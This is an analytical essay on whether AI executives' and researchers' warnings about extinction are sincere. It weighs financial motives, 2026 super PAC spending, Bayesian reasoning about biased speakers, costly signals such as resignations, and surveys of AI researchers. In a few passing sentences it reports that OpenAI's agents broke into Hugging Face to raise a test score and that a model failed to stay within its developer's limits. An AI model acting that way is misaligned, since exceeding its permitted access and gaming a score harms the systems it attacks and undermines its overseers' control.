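Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has described the risks as overblown. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calls Nvidia the world's most valuable company and attributes this to its AI chips. Business Standard reports that stocks slipped on the morning of Trump's posts because a slower buildout could reduce demand for such chips. Huang would therefore lose from a slowdown even if the danger were real. He may still believe what he says, and so may Amodei.

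Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm together, are among the largest investors in AI companies, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). They profit if those companies grow quickly and sell their products with few restrictions. Meta also has a great deal to lose from strict rules, but its chief AI officer still warned about superintelligence in November.

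Yann LeCun's new company needs investors to believe that language models are a dead end. But he already held that view at Meta, so it probably led him to start the company. Amodei has a similar defense, since he was writing about accidents with AI systems in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

The Trump administration has an economic interest in AI's continued growth. The AI buildout, including data centers, has accounted for a large share of economic growth during Trump's second term, and the administration is also counting on AI to raise productivity. Trump wrote, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" Basu adds that AI offers Trump a booming stock market and a race with China that America is winning.

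But denying the danger was not an obvious way to win votes. AI had become a liability for Trump's party before the midterms, and two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said it would do society more harm than good. A president who cared only about the election might have welcomed Amodei's essay.

### What both sides spent on the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, dominated political spending on AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes both as unabashed promoters of AI. Giving to Leading the Future therefore doesn't amount to denying the danger, though it funds opposition to many of the rules sought by people who warn of it.

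Each network depends heavily on a few donors with a stake in AI. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on federal filings, lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Together they supplied about 93 percent of the $80.8 million the network raised. Leading the Future's first-quarter report on the Federal Election Commission's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) shows $25.2 million in receipts, nearly all from Andreessen and Horowitz on one day in February.

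On the other side, Public First Action, a nonprofit in the Public First network, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections and that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. The restriction limits Anthropic's effect on elections less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's other work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

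UA.News' *Independent groups spend $3.1B on US congressional elections* (2026) uses calculations by PaidForPolitics to compare the two sides shortly before the vote. NDTV Profit gives larger totals from after the vote.

| | Groups for lighter rules | Groups for stricter rules | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent for or against congressional candidates by late October | About $36 million | About $25.6 million | UA.News |
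| Spent in total on the midterms | At least $54 million by Leading the Future | Over $63 million by Public First, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| Backed congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 | NDTV Profit |

After the election, Citation Needed put Leading the Future's filed spending on federal candidates at $37.3 million. The larger totals probably include other activities, such as the more than $2 million the network spent on Florida's race for governor. Transfers between committees can also inflate totals. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026) explains that Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.16 million by mid-October, but $47 million of this went to other committees. Adding those committees' spending to the $52.16 million would count the same money twice.

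The most expensive fight was the June primary in New York's 12th District. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future's record of 41 winners is little evidence that it can change results, because many of them ran in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent about $5 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a heavily Republican state. Leading the Future also supported Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, although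 he endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

OpenAI's leaders were on both sides of the argument. Brockman helped pay for the campaign against strict rules, while Altman endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. After the Bores race, Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million because OpenAI's employees objected. Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's essay, but he gave $486 million to super PACs backing Republicans, the party of a president who calls the danger a hoax (Hindustan Times, *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates*, 2026). People donate for many reasons, so their donations are a poor guide to what they believe about AI.

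If the two networks spent equally, the one that wants fewer rules would have an advantage, because blocking a bill takes fewer supporters in Congress than passing one. A federal law normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature. But Alex Jacquez of the advocacy group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than the industry's money.

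### Industries that denied harm

Campaign Legal Center compares the AI industry with oil and drug companies, which have spent heavily on elections and lobbying for decades. It counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms, including money from both Anthropic and Andreessen. The comparison concerns political influence and does not show that anyone is hiding what they know about the danger.

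There is strong evidence that the oil industry cast doubt on climate research that threatened its sales. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the company's internal forecasts from 1977 to 2003 with the warming that followed. Between 63 and 83 percent of the forecasts proved accurate, yet the company publicly stressed the uncertainty of climate science. Tobacco companies also cast doubt on research that threatened their sales.

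Coxon's claim that AI executives are more frightened in private than they sound in public would fit this pattern if documents or other witnesses confirmed it. Exxon's scientists, however, predicted something they could measure, and it happened. No AI company has a comparable record of forecasting extinction, so an executive who doubts the danger is not necessarily hiding anything. Still, the history of the tobacco and oil industries is a good reason to be at least as wary of an industry's reassurances as of its warnings.

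### When both sides have interests

Someone who ignores Amodei because he profits from Anthropic should also ignore Huang because he profits from Nvidia. Neither man's interest is evidence that the other is right. If a reader dismisses both, the danger is still an open question, and it would be a mistake to assume by default that AI is safe.

Some evidence depends much less on either man's honesty. Hugging Face itself reported the attack on it by OpenAI's agents, and independent researchers can repeat tests of what AI systems can do. Public funding would make such research less dependent on the companies, but a government that counts on AI for economic growth also has an interest in the results, so researchers would need the freedom to publish findings it dislikes.

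Better disclosure would also help, because voters can only take a speaker's interests into account if they know about them. Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, campaigns against stricter rules and does not have to name its donors. Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency laws that would let voters see who is paying for a message.

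## What a speaker's motive shows about whether the warning is true

A voter who learns that Dario Amodei profits from Anthropic learns something about Amodei, but it is less clear what she learns about AI. The investor Michael Burry, who foresaw the American housing collapse of 2008, dismissed the warnings of September 2026 as self-serving "hype and puffery". Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, grants that Burry may be right but points out that a self-serving motive would not prove the warnings false. A motive can still make a warning weaker evidence, and simple probability gives a rough idea of how much weaker.

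### When a speaker's interest is a fair objection

People commit the *genetic fallacy* when they judge a claim by its origin and ignore the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The dream was poor evidence for the structure, but later experiments confirmed it.

The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* comes close to this fallacy but avoids it. The essay is about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. The essayist cannot forget that the book comes from "the same community of nerds" that produced Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help build it. That origin alone is no reason to reject the book. But the essayist also argues that much of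 the book's reasoning works only if AI systems become conscious, and a reader can check that objection without knowing anything about the community.

A *circumstantial ad hominem* argues against a claim by appealing to the speaker's circumstances. The philosopher Douglas Walton separated two versions that textbooks often treat as one. In the first, a critic points out that the speaker's conduct conflicts with his words, as when a father who smokes tells his son not to. The father may be a hypocrite, but smoking is still bad for his son. In the second, which Walton called the bias version, the critic points out that the speaker has something to gain. AI companies face both criticisms. When they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing", as Axios put it.

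Walton thought these arguments were reasonable when they gave listeners grounds to ask further questions, and fallacious when someone used them to end the discussion. A speaker's motive matters more when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Employees of AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so they often warn about progress that outsiders cannot observe. If an engineer says that an unreleased model frightens her, her shares in the company are relevant because her word is the only evidence, but they hardly matter if she publishes a test that other laboratories can repeat.

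Whether the speaker would be worse off for being wrong also matters. A television meteorologist gains viewers from a dramatic forecast but loses them if the storms never come. An executive who warns of a catastrophe by 2035 faces little of this pressure to be accurate, since nobody can show before then that he was wrong.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are inconsistent about motives. They promise at the start of their survey to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later decline to say whether any skeptic has a hidden agenda. They also deny that safety research could be a significant scheme to collect money, arguing that humanity would be better off if the researchers proved unnecessary and lost their jobs. The researchers might still prefer to keep their jobs, even though humanity would be better off.

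### How far a warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule describes how new evidence should change the probability of a claim. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

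Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI poses an imminent threat, and then hears an executive warn about it. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance he would give this warning if the threat were real, and a 60 percent chance he would give it even if it were not, because the warning also helps his company. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.6, or about 1.33. Her odds rise from 1 to 9 to about 1.33 to 9, or a probability of about 13 percent.

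The table applies the same rule to other speakers. All the probabilities are invented for illustration.

| What happens | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unaffiliated expert warns | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 40% |
| A company executive warns | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 13% |
| Someone warns who would do so equally readily either way | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 10% |
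| A company warns, and would do so more readily if its technology were stalling | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 7% |
| A company executive stays silent | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5% |

Now suppose the listener believes an expert is unaffiliated, so his warning raises her estimate to 40 percent. She then learns that an AI company pays him and decides that he is no more reliable than the executive. She should lower her estimate to 13 percent. Learning his motive removes most of the support that his warning gave, but it isn't evidence that the warning is false, so she has no reason to go below the 10 percent she started with.

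A critic who wants to push the estimate below 10 percent needs a theory in which companies are more likely to warn if the danger is not real. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions one, that the companies call for a slower pace because they want to cut spending on a race none of them can win. If executives would want this excuse most when their technology is disappointing, the warnings suggest that the technology is weak. With the table's numbers, this lowers the estimate only to 7 percent. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* also observes that people treat AI builders' alarm either as proof of danger or as proof of self-interest. The alarm proves neither if the builders would raise it whether the danger was real or they were only serving their own interests.

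The result depends heavily on how likely a company is to warn when there is no danger. If warnings scare away customers and bring stricter laws, a company will seldom give them without good reason. Lowering the executive's probability of giving a false warning from 0.6 to 0.2 raises the listener's estimate from 13 to about 31 percent. The disputes about advertising and regulatory capture are therefore relevant to whether the danger is real only because they affect this probability.

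The same arithmetic applies to denials. Suppose the head of a chip company would call AI safe with probability 0.9 if it were safe and 0.8 if it were not. His assurance should lower a listener's estimate of the danger from 10 percent to about 9. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups were behind much of the online campaign against people who warn about AI. If he is right, the campaign's claims deserve little weight. He accepts that well-funded groups on the other side deserve skepticism too.

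Sometimes the motive for a warning and the danger it describes have the same cause. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate from Mozilla that open-weight models were just over four months behind the best American closed models. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute considers many of the companies' safety views "very genuinely held", but thinks competition from cheaper models makes the companies vulnerable. The short gap gives OpenAI a commercial reason to want limits on open models. It also means that if a closed model can help someone attack a power grid, anyone may be able to download a similar model a few months later.

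### When speakers influence one another

Two experts' warnings are much stronger evidence than one if the experts reached their conclusions separately. Suppose each expert is six times as likely to give the warning if it is true as if it is false. The first warning raises a listener's estimate that it is true from 10 to 40 percent, and a second, independent warning raises it to 80 percent. If the second expert just repeats whatever the first one says, the estimate stays at 40 percent.

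Most real cases are somewhere in between. Suppose that once the first expert has warned, the second would join him with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. The second warning then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the estimated probability of danger from 40 to 50 percent. A letter with a thousand signatures can therefore be much weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions.

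Many people who warn about AI have influenced one another. Daniel Kokotajlo advised Jacob Coxon before his resignation, and Amodei and Paul Christiano wrote a paper on AI safety together early in their careers in the field. But influence does not always make an opinion worthless. A mathematician who checks every line of a proof she heard from a friend and agrees with it adds evidence that it is correct, even though she would never have thought of it herself. Skeptics also read and encourage each other, so it would be unfair to treat only the other side's opinions as copies.

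### Scott Alexander's three arguments

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers the theories about corporate plots "clearly false". He gives three reasons in "AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot" (October 2026): experts without ties to the companies are just as worried, the founders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be very foolish. Alexander is a participant in this debate, having helped the AI Futures Project write its scenario *AI 2027*, but this matters little because readers can check most of his evidence.

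For the first argument, he cites a survey of mostly academic AI researchers, individuals such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people who left the companies. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and later put the chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level at "50/50". Kokotajlo left in 2024 and puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent.

Some of these people were less independent than Alexander suggests. He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for about ten years when he resigned to speak about the danger. Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Still, Hinton left Google before he became prominent for his warnings, and Bengio spent his career at a university, so pay from AI companies does not explain why either man warns about AI.

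The argument works well against the claim that companies invented the fear of AI, but less well as a defense of any particular executive. A doctor with no financial interest in a drug may recommend it because it works, while the drug company's salesman recommends it because he earns a commission. Alexander notes in passing that Yann LeCun, who is not worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. If he means this as a reason to discount LeCun's opinion, he is making the kind of argument he rejects when people use it against Amodei.

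For his second argument, Alexander cites a 62-page debate from October 2013 in which Amodei discussed AI safety strategy with Yudkowsky and others. Amodei did not yet work in the technology industry, and he co-founded Anthropic more than seven years later. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped to get competing organizations to cooperate on safety. He already feared an arms race in which each would neglect safety to be first.

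Amodei also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. According to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid such a race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's leaders, kept returning to "So how do we raise more money?" This is one man's memory of a meeting, but it suggests that people at the same company with similar financial interests could have very different priorities.

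Elon Musk said in 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and that he was increasingly inclined to favor some regulatory oversight. He later gave $10 million to AI safety work. Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in January 2014, so Alexander is not quite right that Musk had no business ventures in AI when he first gave a warning. Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he had wanted to keep an eye on the technology rather than make money.

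In 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman warned about superhuman AI and called on governments to regulate the technology. Musk also called for regulation, and neither man then led an AI company that it could protect from competitors. This counts against the claim that they invented the danger later as an excuse for regulation.

The dates are better evidence of sincerity for Amodei than for Altman. Altman published his dramatic essay about AI ten months before OpenAI was launched, as someone planning to raise money for an AI company might well do. A reader of The Obsolete Newsletter, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, suggested that Altman had used the fear of extinction to win support for OpenAI and played it down when it became inconvenient. Lovely agreed that this was possible, and thinks OpenAI has gained more from such hype than anyone else. But he guesses that Altman believed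 what he wrote in 2015, a year after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had made the subject popular.

A skeptic can also accept that all three men were sincere and reply that they founded AI companies because of these beliefs. Someone who thinks AI will decide humanity's fate has a stronger reason to start a company that builds it than someone who thinks AI is just another kind of software. We should therefore expect the founders of AI companies to believe in its enormous power, whether or not they are right. Their early statements are good evidence that money did not create the belief, but poor evidence that the belief is true.

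Alexander's third argument is that the plots would be "incredibly dumb". Lovely's newsletter gives Mark Zuckerberg as an example of an executive who thought so. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. The blogger thezvi writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage employees from discussing extinction in public. He thinks a company that wanted to spread the fear would not silence the people who feel it most.

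Companies usually want to control their message even when they like its content. A car maker may advertise its cars' speed without wanting its engineers to discuss speed with reporters. Evan Hubinger warned of extinction publicly while working at Anthropic, so that company's control is far from complete.

The third argument also assumes that companies avoid foolish strategies. Many do not, and some versions of the alleged plot would not be foolish. For example, a company could warn the public loudly and then offer legislators a mild law. In autumn 2026, a draft bill leaked that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. In *AI #191*, thezvi described it as similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. He found Anthropic's first explanations poor and Amodei's later response better. The draft shows that Anthropic can raise public alarm while asking for a weaker law than others want. It does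 not show why Anthropic wrote it, since a company might propose a weak bill because it thinks a strong one cannot pass.

Alexander's case is therefore strong against the theory that executives invented the danger to make money. But it doesn't rule out that they believe in the danger and also use it. His evidence about the past could not refute that weaker theory, and "clearly false" is too strong a description of it.

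### What a costly signal can show

One way to judge sincerity is to look at what people give up for their beliefs. A *costly signal* is a sacrifice that is evidence of sincerity because an insincere person would not make it. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence, who asked in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) why employers pay educated workers more even if their education taught them nothing useful.

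In a version of his example, employers would pay able workers 2 units and others 1, but cannot tell them apart. Able workers find studying easier, so the effort of earning a degree is equivalent to losing 0.75 units of pay for them and 1.5 for the others. If employers pay the higher wage to anyone with a degree, the extra 1 unit is worth the effort only for able workers. Employers can then identify them by their degrees, even if they learned nothing. A signal therefore works if sending it is too burdensome for those who would use it to deceive, even if it is easy for others.

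Talking about extinction requires little sacrifice, but giving up shares can cost a lot of money. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI, although Alexander reports that refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI later released former employees from such agreements. That does not weaken the signal of his sincerity much, because the signal depends on what he expected to lose when he refused.

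Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. Alexander thinks this probably cost him millions of dollars. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still has some financial interest because he owns shares in OpenAI, but he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. His resignation also made him famous, which may benefit him, though few employees who resign can count on fame.

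An employee who thought the danger was nonsense could have stayed two more months and collected the money, so Coxon's decision to leave is fairly good evidence that he believes what he says. It is much weaker evidence about Anthropic. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to get ahead of competitors, but feared it would do so later under pressure. Robert O'Callahan, whose resignation thezvi reports, left Google because he was working on chips that would make AI faster and cheaper. These people know what they worked on, but their resignations are better evidence of their convictions than of the probability of extinction.

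### Pauses, delays and a broken pledge

Companies can send costly signals too. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it paused the training of its most capable models. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within OpenAI's limits in internal tests. A company that cared only about this year's sales would have been reluctant to make these decisions.

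OpenAI's pauses and shelved release are good evidence that it takes disobedient systems seriously, but weaker evidence that its leaders fear extinction. The company was also under pressure from lawmakers after its agents' break-ins, and a company can withdraw a faulty product without believing that the technology threatens civilization.

OpenAI's delayed listing is weaker evidence that Sam Altman believes his warning than it first appears, because he gave up little that the company had definitely planned to do. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports an interview in which Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and said the company had work to do on safety and alignment. He also called a 10 percent chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade unacceptable. But Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*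 (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027, though she left an earlier listing possible. She also said that the $122 billion OpenAI had raised in March gave it flexibility.

But the companies are still racing. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate. Semafor reported that under the revised policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A promise like this signals sincerity only if the company keeps it when doing so requires a sacrifice. By withdrawing the pledge, Anthropic showed that there was a sacrifice it would not make to keep it.

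Anthropic's leaders may still believe in the danger. In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translated into Turkish, Coxon said that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but think they must get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had never fully taken the risks to heart. His explanation fits Amodei's 2017 fear of an arms race, although Amodei has since co-founded one of the companies in that race.

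Suppose a listener thinks an executive is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. She also thinks half of sincere executives would keep racing because they distrust their rivals, while all insincere ones would. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, so learning that he keeps racing lowers her estimate of the chance that he is sincere from 50 to 33 percent. These numbers are also invented, but they show why racing can count against sincerity without disproving it.

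Alexander and thezvi both take the risk of extinction seriously, but they disagree about whether people who do may keep working on AI. Alexander has argued against what he calls "SURA", stopping unilaterally and raising awareness, because he thinks it would leave less careful people in charge if the race continues. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi replies that someone who is helping to build a thing that might kill everyone should normally stop. An engineer who stays at Anthropic may therefore simply agree with Alexander, though her salary makes his view more comfortable to hold.

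### Sincere but mistaken

Even hostile critics often accept that the people who warn about AI mean what they say. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, an attack on their politics in a partisan newsletter, calls most of them "genuinely sincere". The more interesting doubt is whether a large group of intelligent, sincere people could all be wrong.

Brown, in *Screaming in a windowless van*, relies on a technologist who argues that the industry's leaders formed their ideas from bad science fiction and from the AI methods common before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Those older systems learned by trial and error to maximize a reward, so it made sense to worry about what they would do to get it. They worked well only in limited worlds such as video games. This may explain where some of the fears came from, but developers now also train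 language models by trial and error on tasks. The attack on Hugging Face, carried out in pursuit of a test score, is the kind of behavior people feared from the older systems.

Self-selection could also produce a mistaken consensus. Greenwood (2026) satirizes the field in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagining that the United States had ignored aviation experts and paid "oddball drone bloggers" to study whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and attack people with drones. The bloggers all consider this likely, which is presumably why they took the job. In *The Flood*, Leicht, who is more sympathetic to AI safety, calls the employees of frontier developers "a highly idiosyncratic crowd" convinced of AI's singular importance.

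This effect can be strong. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 computer scientists, 5 percent fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. If 20 percent of the worried ones go into AI safety but only 1 percent of the others do, the field gains 100 worried people and 95 who are not. More than half of the field is then worried, although nobody has discovered anything or changed their mind. This is a good reason to look at the opinions of AI researchers in general as well as those of safety specialists.

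But self-selection also occurs in fields whose experts are right. People who worry about earthquakes are probably more likely to become seismologists, and we still ask seismologists where to build a hospital. Self-selection affects the skeptics too, since someone who thinks language models are a dead end is unlikely to apply to Anthropic. Asking new employees about the danger before they start work, and again two years later, could help separate the effect of selection from the effect of what they saw there. If they became more worried, however, the cause could be either the models or their colleagues.

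Colleagues can strongly influence a person's judgment. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several of his assistants had given the same wrong answer. On average, participants went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time, although the right one was easy to see. The probability of an AI catastrophe is much harder to judge than the length of a line. Axios describes an Anthropic employee who works with AI all day and then spends nights and weekends discussing it with similarly obsessed people. In such a group, a person may come to regard a 20 percent chance of extinction as moderate because everyone else's estimate is between 10 and 50 percent.

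Conformity can also make people less worried, or at least less willing to say so. Thezvi attributes the silence of current employees mainly to cultural pressure. Conformity can also spread beliefs other than the fear of AI. Coxon told Mills that there was "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, Anthropic's employees could be correct about the danger of AI but wrong about how reckless their rivals are, which is the belief that keeps them in the race.

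## What surveys of AI researchers and forecasters show

Surveys of AI researchers are a good check on the suspicion that fear of AI comes mainly from people who profit from it. A professor with no ties to a frontier developer gains very little by telling a survey team that AI might end in disaster, since her answer is one among hundreds or thousands and doesn't help sell anyone's product. The surveys give some idea of how many people in the field share the worry and when they expect AI to become far more capable. They cannot establish how likely a catastrophe is, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate from.

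### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions were nearly identical each time, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the answers are fairly easy to compare. The 2024 results came out in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

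For the 2024 round of its survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. They answered in December 2024, 21 months before the results appeared.

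AI Impacts asked respondents how likely progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 18.3 percent. AI Impacts randomly gave some respondents a version of the question about people's inability to control advanced AI, and others a version about the next 100 years. Across all three versions, 51 percent of respondents put the probability at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

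| Answers collected | Respondents | Median probability of an outcome as bad as extinction | Year by which human-level AI is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

"Human-level AI" here means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, a stricter standard than the term suggests. The 2016 figure for bad outcomes comes from a slightly different question. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), respondents divided 100 percent among five kinds of long-run outcome, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with extinction given as the example of an extremely bad outcome.

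The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but that may exaggerate how much opinion changed. People favor round numbers, so many answer 5 or 10 percent and few answer 7. Suppose 48 of 100 respondents say 10 percent or more, and the next few all say 5. The median is then 5 percent. If three of them change their answer from 5 to 10, the median becomes 10 percent, although the other 97 answers are the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents in the 2023 round gave at least 10 percent, depending on the question. The share in 2024 was 51 percent, so concern probably rose, but by less than the doubling suggests. The response rate also fell, from 15 percent to 10, and a change in who answered could explain part of the increase.

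Most respondents in 2024 (72 percent) wanted more research on AI safety. This view was already common before ChatGPT existed. In 2016, 47 percent of researchers held it, and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported 68 percent support. Respondents were divided about slowing down. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster one, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one.

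### What the 10 percent refers to

People who quote the survey often simplify it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence with present methods, said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median researcher sees something like a 10 percent chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The survey question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose their say over the future, so the 10 percent includes those too.

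AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that nobody knows how the probability divides between the two outcomes, but mentions some evidence that literal extinction accounts for a small part of it. Several respondents wrote in other risks when given the chance, and in AI Impacts' experience, researchers often express more concern about problems other than extinction.

Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten keeps the full wording, and his figures match the published ones, although his "over half" is only 51 percent. He adds that current numbers would probably be higher, which is a reasonable guess from the trend.

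The survey gives less support to the claim that the danger is imminent. The main question has no deadline, and even the version with one allows a hundred years. A respondent who expects human-level AI in 2042 could give a catastrophe a 10 percent chance and think it would come in the 2060s. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within ten years is similar in size but much more alarming. Skeptics who think the danger is far away can therefore accept the survey, but those who say there is no danger at all will find it harder to claim that the field agrees with them.

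### Why so few name extinction as their main worry

Skeptics often cite a different result, from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues suspected that a few powerful voices dominated the public debate, so they surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3 percent of the answers were about existential risk.

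Some headlines overstate this finding. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) presents the share of researchers for whom it is the greatest worry as the share who worry about it at all. Ananya Karanam, a member of the research team, gave her own article a similar headline, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, and answered the question with "Our survey suggests not".

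A researcher can think extinction is fairly likely and still name something else as her biggest worry. For example, she might see a 5 percent chance of extinction this century and a 90 percent chance that fake videos will badly damage elections within five years. If she can name only one worry, she may well choose the videos, because that harm is nearly certain and close. If all 4,000 respondents thought as she does, none would name extinction, even though each put its chance at 5 percent.

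In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent of respondents considered AI's help in spreading false information a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77 percent said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46 percent said so about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Yet the median respondent put the probability of extinction or something similar at 10 percent.

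The 3 percent figure is evidence against interpreting the AI Impacts results to mean that researchers believe there is a one in ten chance AI will kill their children. We would expect anyone who believed that to mention it before fake news. Researchers may expect extinction to happen long after their lifetimes, or have permanent disempowerment in mind and find it hard to picture. Or 10 percent may just be a number that came to mind when someone asked for one. The same doubt applies to the voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely but did not treat AI as an important issue.

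Grace thinks the method behind the 3 percent figure is worse than her own. AI Impacts points out that only 4 percent of the people O'Donovan's team contacted responded, that the team excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys, and that it did not clearly explain how it chose whom to ask. Grace is defending a competing survey, but these are fair points. Most of the researchers her own team contacted did not respond either.

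Researchers also expect a lot of good from AI. Tech Brew (2025) reported, apparently from an early release of the same University College London survey, that 54 percent thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9 percent thought it had more risks. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56 percent of AI experts, but only 17 percent of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over twenty years. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance to an "extremely good" outcome and a 5 percent chance to an "extremely bad" one. Researchers are on average more hopeful than the public, though many also see a significant chance of disaster.

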